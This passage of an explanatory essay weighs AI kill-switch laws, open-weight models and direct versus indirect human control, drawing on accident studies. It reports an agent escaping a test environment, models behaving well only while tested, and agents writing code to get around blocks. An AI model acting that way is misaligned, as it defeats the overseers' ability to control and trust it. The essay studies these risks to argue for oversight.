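The title of the Examiner piece makes a stronger claim, that a compulsory kill switch would cause the disaster. A kill switch could certainly cause a smaller one if hospitals, banks and airlines come to depend on a few models, because a criminal who learns how to trigger a shutdown could disrupt all of them together. A false shutdown order might be enough, so a company needs a way to verify orders that is reliable but fast enough for a real shutdown to work.

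Lieu's bill reduces this danger by leaving the switch with the company, whose staff carry out the Secretary's order. The government therefore doesn't need a computer that can turn off every model in the country, and such a computer would be an attractive target. However, relying on the company's staff adds delay, and they might refuse the order.

Officials could misuse the power too. The definition of loss of control is broad enough that a government could find an incident at a company it disliked, perhaps one whose model gave embarrassing answers before an election. The report to Congress and the right to go to court make this harder. But under the bill, freedom-of-information laws don't cover the non-public information that companies submit, so outsiders might never see the evidence. Secrecy is reasonable for details of how to attack a power grid, but publishing the type of incident and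 the reason for choosing a shutdown over a milder measure would give critics something to check without helping an attacker.

An order from California could also affect people outside the state, because most leading American developers have offices there but serve customers everywhere. If state officials shut down a model to protect Californians, a bank in Ohio could lose the agent it uses to detect fraud, even though the bank's customers had no vote in choosing those officials. A state could limit its order to users within its borders, but only if the company can tell where users are, and someone elsewhere could still use the model to attack the power grid.

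### Models whose weights are public

None of these laws can recall a model that people have already downloaded. Once a developer publishes a model's weights, anyone with suitable computers can run a copy. If the government then orders a shutdown, the developer can close its own service but can't stop copies running on other people's machines. SB 1047 therefore limited a full shutdown to copies the developer controlled.

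Lieu's bill only partly addresses the problem. It applies to companies that offer a model through a hosted service or a similar connection, so a developer that did no more than publish its weights might be exempt. A large cloud company that hosted the same model for paying customers could be covered if it earned $500 million from such technology. Cutting off those customers would still be worthwhile, because many lack the computers or staff to run a large model themselves. CISA would have to consider how developers release weights when it updates the definitions, but it could not recall weights already released.

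A bank benefits from running its fraud-detection agent on a downloaded model because it can stop the agent whenever it likes, and no order to the developer would switch the agent off. Such an order would also fail to stop a criminal using the model to steal from the bank's customers. The authorities would have to find the criminal's computers or persuade whoever rents them out to disconnect them. If a model is dangerous enough to justify a kill switch, the last dependable time to intervene is therefore before the developer publishes the weights.

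## The argument that both are needed

An employee who releases one customer's account does nothing for customers at other banks. A law on wrongful freezes may protect all of them eventually, but it can't pay anyone's rent this afternoon. The argument for having both kinds of control rests on five premises:

1. Rules written in advance cannot foresee every case.
2. People cannot judge every action at a machine's speed and scale.
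3. A person who intervenes needs means, information and authority, which rules supply.
4. Rules bind only if someone can finally stop a violation.
5. Two safeguards that fail for different reasons protect better than one.

If the premises hold, both kinds of control are necessary, because removing either would leave some serious failures uncontrolled. The two together may still not be sufficient, just as a car with both brakes and steering can still crash.

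### Cases that rules miss and people never see

Even people with strong reasons to write good workplace rules can't foresee everything. Drawing on decades of research into industrial accidents, Rasmussen (1997) reports in *Risk management in a dynamic society* that workers practically never follow instructions to the letter, even in nuclear power stations. Whoever writes an instruction usually has one task in mind, while the worker has several to do at once. Civil servants can even strike by following every rule exactly.

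A rule can deal with unforeseen cases by forbidding the agent to act in them. For example, the bank could let its agent freeze an account only when a payment matches one of twenty known kinds of fraud. This rule covers every payment, but it lets through any fraud that isn't on the list. So the premise is really that no rule can handle every case well.

The premise about people is true, since one employee can't carefully read 600 freezes a day and air-defence crews may have only a couple of seconds to decide. But direct control doesn't require a person to judge every action, because they can instead check a sample, approve a batch, or decide whether the agent should keep running. The premise therefore shows only that something else has to restrain the agent in the cases nobody reads.

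Leaving ordinary cases to rules and strange ones to people works only if the strange cases reach a person.

### How each kind depends on the other

The partial meltdown at Three Mile Island, a nuclear power station in Pennsylvania, shows what can happen when people can intervene but lack the information they need. As Elish (2019) recounts in *Moral Crumple Zones*, two workers clearing a blocked pipe on 28 March 1979 accidentally cut off part of the cooling system. The reactor shut itself down as planned, but a relief valve jammed open and cooling water drained away. Backup pipes couldn't replace the water because someone had left their valves closed after a test two days earlier, and nothing in the control room showed that they were closed.

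The operators also had no direct reading of the cooling water level. They inferred it from another tank, which stayed full, and concluded that there was too much water. They then used their power to override the automatic system and switched off the remaining emergency pumps, which made the accident worse. The reactor went without adequate cooling for more than sixteen hours, and over a third of its core melted.

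Direct control depends on indirect control almost trivially, because fitting a gauge or a stop button is itself indirect control. Whether a law has to require the gauge is more open to dispute. OpenAI built Control Room before any law required a central stop system, while Knight Capital lacked proper emergency procedures despite a rule that called for them. A law matters most when an accident would mainly harm people outside the company.

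The premise that rules bind only if someone can stop a violation is too strong. A large enough fine can persuade a profitable bank to comply, and nobody has to restrain an agent that lacks permission to freeze salary accounts. But neither fines nor permission limits work on a criminal who runs a stolen model, or on a start-up that will go bankrupt anyway. A regulator can order them to stop, but if they refuse, someone has to disconnect the system.

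### Safety as nested control

Rasmussen describes safety as control at several levels of society. Each level sets goals and limits for the one below and needs reports from it. The table applies his levels to the bank, with rough, illustrative times.

| Level | What it tells the level below | What it needs to hear back | Time to respond |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government | Laws | Safety reviews and accident analyses | Years |
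| Regulator | Regulations | Incident reports | Months |
| Company | Policy | Reviews of operations | Weeks |
| Management | Plans, such as which freezes need approval | Logs and work reports | Days |
| Staff | Actions on the agent itself | Observations of what the agent is doing | Minutes |

The fast loops operate inside the slow ones. When the employee cancels a wrongful freeze, she corrects one case and records it. If her log shows the same error every Friday, her manager can change the agent's permissions. If several banks report the error, the regulator can change the test that every fraud agent must pass. Without the log, the employee would have to cancel the same freezes every week, and nobody above her would know that the agent needed changing.

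Rasmussen asks whether the people at each level know the goal in a form they can act on, can see what is actually happening, are competent to correct it, and are committed to doing so. A law requiring banks to treat customers fairly gives the employee little help with a particular account freeze, so someone has to turn it into an instruction, such as telephoning the customer before freezing a salary account. Rasmussen also warns that "no control system will perform better than its measuring channel", so the information people receive limits how well they can control what happens.

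The levels also change at different speeds. Rasmussen observed in 1997 that technology was changing faster than management, and management faster than legislation. American regulators typically needed six to ten years to write detailed safety rules, and had come to rely more on employers' general duty to keep workplaces free of recognised hazards. Like management-based regulation, this duty leaves the details to each company, which must give regulators evidence of what it has done.

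Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, developed a related account called STAMP, the framework that Barrett and colleagues applied to AI. *Accident analysis and systems thinking* (2016) quotes her description of organisations as levels with "control processes operating at the interfaces between levels". In STAMP, an accident happens when these controls fail to keep interactions between the system's parts within safe limits, even if no single part breaks.

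Engineers at a chemical plant had programmed a computer to sound an alarm and leave all the controls as they were whenever it detected a fault. One day it detected low oil in a gearbox just after a catalyst had entered the reactor, when it had only begun to increase the flow of cooling water. It sounded the alarm and kept the flow low, as instructed. The reactor overheated and released its contents into the air, although every component had worked as specified.

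The bank could have a similar accident. Suppose the agent puts a doubtful salary payment on hold and asks an employee for approval at 5:55 p.m. Her shift ends at six, so she follows the policy and leaves the request for the morning. The customer's rent payment fails at midnight. Separate tests of the agent and the employee would find nothing wrong with either. In *A powerful new approach to loss prevention*, Leveson (2026) says that most safety engineering tools are 50 to 70 years old and rest on incomplete assumptions about what causes accidents.

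### When both safeguards fail together

Some simple arithmetic shows how much a second safeguard can help. Suppose the bank's agent develops 1,000 faults a year. Indirect control, in the form of testing and built-in limits, misses 10 per cent of them. Direct control by the fraud team misses 20 per cent. If the two are independent, a fault that gets past the limits is no more likely than any other to get past the staff. Both then miss

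0.20 × 0.10 = 0.02,

or 2 per cent. That is 20 faults a year, compared with 100 if the bank had only the limits and 200 if it had only the staff.

Suppose that a common cause defeats both safeguards in 5 per cent of cases, while each still misses the same share overall. For example, the developer's tests and the employee's screen might rely on the same incorrect customer records. Of the 1,000 faults, 50 get past both this way. Among the other 950, the staff miss 150 and the limits miss 50. If those misses are independent, about 8 more faults (150 × 50 ÷ 950) get past both. The total is 58, or 5.8 per cent, nearly three times as many as before.

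In general, if direct control misses a share *d* of faults, indirect control misses a share *i*, and a common cause defeats both in a share *c*, the share that both miss is

*c* + (*d* − *c*)(*i* − *c*) / (1 − *c*).

The formula can help the bank decide what to improve.

| Situation | Faults that both miss, out of 1,000 |
|---|---|
| The safeguards are independent | 20 |
| A common cause defeats both in 5 per cent of cases | 58 |
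| The same, but better training halves the staff's other misses | 54 |
| The same, but the bank removes half of the common cause | 33 |
| The staff miss every fault that the limits miss | 100 |

Better training would prevent only 4 of the 58 combined failures, while correcting half of the shared records would prevent 25. In the last row, the fraud team adds nothing to the limits, even though it still catches 80 per cent of all faults. A bank that measures each safeguard separately can't tell which row describes it, so it also needs to check how often the staff catch the faults that get past the limits.

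Rasmussen's work suggests that it is normal for failures to share a cause. He analyses the capsizing of the ferry *Herald of Free Enterprise* off Zeebrugge, Belgium, in 1987. The people responsible for its cargo, passengers, schedule and crew each made decisions that saved time or money, but none of them could see how those decisions combined. Rasmussen concludes that this and several other major accidents happened because cost pressure had gradually pushed whole organisations towards danger, not because independent errors coincided by chance.

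Having several safeguards can even hide this drift. When one stops working, the others usually prevent an accident, so nobody notices. The closed valves at Three Mile Island had no visible effect for two days. Similarly, the bank's staff could stop reading proposals while the built-in limits were still catching most mistakes. If managers then cut the testing budget, they would weaken the only safeguard still working.

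The premise about two safeguards therefore holds if they fail for different reasons, but an organisation has to work to keep it that way. The bank could give the testers and the fraud team separate budgets and managers, and have them check the agent against separate records. It could also test each safeguard with the other switched off, using old cases so that no customer is harmed.

### When a human check excuses a bad system

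A human check can also do harm if it makes a bad system look acceptable. *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (Green, 2021) surveys 41 policy documents, including laws, bills, official guidance and manuals. Some restrict decisions made solely by a machine, some let an official override the machine, and some require "meaningful" human involvement, which generally means that the official should also understand the algorithm and consider other evidence.

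Green found little evidence that people can do these things reliably. Police in London judged matches from a live facial recognition system to be correct three times as often as they were. American judges often overrode software that recommended releasing defendants before trial, frequently to detain them. Explaining the software's output didn't reliably help, and sometimes made people trust wrong answers more.

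Green's second criticism is that policies calling for human oversight legitimise flawed systems. In 2016 Wisconsin's Supreme Court let judges use COMPAS, software that estimates how likely a defendant is to be arrested again, as long as they kept their discretion. The court upheld Eric Loomis's sentence partly because the lower court would have imposed the same one without the score. Green objects that there is no reason to use a score that can't change any sentence, and that if it can, the court should have asked whether it was accurate and fair enough to do so.

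Before an agency uses an algorithm, Green would require it to explain in writing why the algorithm suits the decision and to give evidence that any human oversight works. The public would then review the explanation, and the agency could go ahead only with approval. At the bank, a similar rule would require managers to show, before launch, that the agent is accurate enough and that reviewers catch enough of its mistakes.

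This is a strong objection to adding a reviewer to a doubtful system and calling it safe, but a weaker one to direct control in general. Green defines human oversight as judgment at the moment an algorithm makes a particular prediction or decision, so most of the evidence concerns individual cases. An employee who is worse than the agent at recognising fraud may still be able to see that it has frozen 2,000 accounts in an hour. Green also cites an evaluation in which child welfare staff in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, successfully overrode many of an algorithm's errors, and accepts that research could improve oversight further. But Green believes that even perfect oversight would not justify a system whose purpose is unjust.

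### When the nearest person takes the blame

Elish objects that a person with limited control can take the blame for an accident, which protects the technology's reputation. Elish calls this a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. After the Three Mile Island accident, newspapers blamed human error. One report mentioned only at the end that the plant's design made it hard for operators to see what was going on.

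The same thing happened after Air France Flight 447 crashed into the Atlantic in 2009, killing all 228 people on board. Ice had blocked the sensors that measure airspeed, so the autopilot disconnected and the pilots had to fly in a situation they didn't understand. News reports focused on their mistakes, although Airbus already knew about the icing problem and had begun replacing the sensors on that model. Elish argues that years of automated flying had also left some of the crew with little practice at flying by hand.

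The rules for certifying autopilots made this worse. Under these rules, an autopilot counts as working correctly if it gives the pilot a specified time to take over. If the pilot then can't cope, only the pilot appears to have failed, because the equipment did what it was certified to do. Elish suggests certification should also cover how people and machines work together. Such tests might also reveal dangerous combinations like the one at the chemical plant.

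Operators don't always take the blame for an accident. In the 1980s the Therac-25, a computerised radiotherapy machine, gave several patients massive overdoses. The technicians could not have known that it had malfunctioned, and investigators had months to trace the fault to the software before the accidents became widely known. Elish therefore expects misplaced blame mainly when an accident is sudden and public and someone nearby seems to have been in charge. Elish also accepts that automation has made flying much safer overall.

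Direct control can weaken indirect control when the wrong person takes the blame. Suppose the bank's contract makes the employee answerable for every wrongful freeze but gives her 96 seconds to review each freeze. If a customer loses her home because of a wrongful freeze, the bank can dismiss the employee and leave the agent unchanged. Fines and lawsuits would give the bank a reason to fix the agent, but only if they fall on the people who chose the agent and set the workload. Rules that give someone a stop button must therefore also hold her responsible only for what she could have prevented.

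### Agents that should not exist

Some researchers think people should not build systems that can escape human control. *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* (Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) ranks systems by how much they decide for themselves. At the lowest level, a model's output has no effect on what the program does next. At higher levels, the model chooses between paths, selects tools, and decides which steps to take and when to stop. A fully autonomous agent writes and runs new code beyond the limits its developers set.

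Mitchell and colleagues reviewed research and product descriptions for the likely benefits and risks at each level of agent autonomy. They found that giving up more control brings more risks, especially to safety, privacy and security. At every level below full autonomy, developers decide what code the agent can use, so they can block it from contacting outsiders, for instance. An agent that writes its own code might get around such a block. Mitchell and colleagues found no clear benefit that would justify this risk, and they prefer agents that leave people some control.

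They also point to a false alarm in 1980, when American computers reported more than 2,000 Soviet missiles on their way. Bomber crews ran to their stations before people compared different warning systems and discovered the error. The example supports having a person make the final decision, but that person also needed a second warning system without the same error.

The review compares kinds of risk but doesn't measure how often each level of agent causes harm. It is also somewhat unclear about where full autonomy begins. In its ranking, any model that creates and runs new code is fully autonomous, which would include many programming agents now in ordinary use. Its written definition adds that the agent must go beyond its preset limits. By that definition, a programming agent confined to a secure test environment is acceptable and becomes fully autonomous only if it can get out. OpenAI's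 models got out of one in July 2026, although nobody had intended to build an agent without limits.

A ban would therefore depend on whether developers can show that an agent's limits hold. Mitchell and colleagues call for methods to verify this, along with reliable override systems and policies that preserve human oversight. Their position is close to the argument for both kinds of control, but they add that a rule should stop developers from building a system if nobody can keep direct control of it.

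### Systems more capable than their overseers

A more pessimistic view is that neither kind of control will be enough for systems more capable than the people overseeing them. Manheim and Homewood say it is far from clear that anyone can ever control frontier systems robustly. They cite some researchers who think robust control is fundamentally impossible and others who think it may require new designs.

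Direct control can fail because a person can't reject a bad action she doesn't recognise as bad. An engineer who can't follow a program written by a model may have to rely on the model's explanation of it. Indirect control has a related problem. Testers can check only for dangers they have thought of, and a model that detects a test might behave well only until the test ends.

In the earlier calculation, a large advantage in ability could be a common cause that defeats both safeguards. If it did so in 40 per cent of cases, at least 400 of the 1,000 faults would get past both, however carefully the bank trained its staff or wrote its rules. Nobody knows the real figure, and the example doesn't show that control is impossible. But METR's main reason for judging the risk from Anthropic's models to be low is that the models have limited ability, and that reason weakens with each more capable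 model.

Tao (2025) is much more optimistic in *The Decision Path to Control AI Risks Completely*. Tao proposes three controls inside AI systems and three in society, including building in shut-off switches, making AI follow the law, and limiting its access to resources. Tao argues that together they could reduce the risks substantially, leaving only "residual human errors". One reason is that AI runs on chips that people control. If people keep the power switches physical, software alone can't operate them.

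A physical switch is a sensible safeguard for a data centre, but someone has to know when to use it, and no single switch can shut down every copy of a downloaded model. Tao acknowledges that the number of users, their different motives and AI's growing power to persuade people would make complete control extremely difficult. Human error also remains a large risk. At Three Mile Island and on the *Herald of Free Enterprise*, ordinary human decisions were enough to defeat several safeguards at once.

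### The cost of control and what else can help

Other critics accept that rules can reduce harm but think they hold back innovation and competition too much. A rule that costs every developer $2 million takes 40 per cent of a company's yearly revenue if that revenue is $5 million, but only 0.004 per cent if it is $50 billion. The rule could therefore protect the largest developers from new rivals. Developers in countries without the rule would also have an advantage.

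Delay can also harm the public. If a safety review holds back a better fraud-prevention agent for six months, and that agent would have prevented ten more thefts a day, about 1,800 more customers lose money. Lawmakers should weigh these thefts against the wrongful freezes that the review prevents. Manheim and Homewood likewise say that when the burden of supervising a system outweighs the risk, developers should say so openly and explain why.

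This is a good reason to choose cheaper rules, or to apply strict ones only to dangerous systems. It is a weaker reason to have no indirect control, because direct control depends on indirect control. Tao also warns that overly restrictive laws can stifle innovation, and recommends a minimum set of laws.

In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan expect AI to be transformative and its abilities to keep improving quickly, but argue that the pace of its effects will depend more on how people and organisations change. They call for institutional reform and describe society's resilience as the most neglected defence against AI risks.

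Institutional reform can strengthen indirect control, for example by giving a regulator the staff to inspect fraud software. Resilience, by contrast, reduces the damage when control fails. The bank could offer emergency cash to anyone with a frozen account, and landlords could agree to wait a week for rent when a bank confirms its mistake. These measures would not prevent any of the 58 faults that both safeguards missed, but fewer customers would lose their homes. Resilience helps most when people can recover from the harm, and it can't replace control when a single failure could kill them.

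### When one kind could be enough

Not every system needs both. Indirect control can be enough for a well-understood system in stable surroundings, such as a fuel-injection pump. Green allows mostly or entirely automated decisions if an algorithm has passed rigorous, public tests and the decision needs little individual discretion. Too much human involvement could then make the results worse. Checking afterwards may also be enough if someone can easily reverse mistakes before they cause further harm.

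Direct control can be nearly enough for a small, slow task. Someone who uses an AI tool to draft three letters a week can read each one before sending it. A special law or testing standard would add little, though the tool still has to wait for the user's approval. If a decision requires a lot of discretion and the algorithm is untrustworthy, Green recommends leaving the decision entirely to people. Manheim and Homewood mention uses that arguably need no further supervision, such as a text adventure game built on a model that already has safeguards.

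The bank's agent doesn't fit any of these descriptions, because it works too fast for people to check everything, it meets situations its developer didn't foresee, and its mistakes can cause someone to lose their home. The argument that such a system needs both kinds of control is strong, even with the weaker versions of some premises.

A system can also move from one group to another without a change to its software. Manheim and Homewood give the example of a self-driving car that relies on someone inside to take over when heavy rain blinds its sensors. This may work for adults who can drive, but it fails if a parent uses the car to send children to school. A car that pulls over and waits for instructions has a similar weakness if it starts making deliveries with nobody inside to notice that something is wrong.
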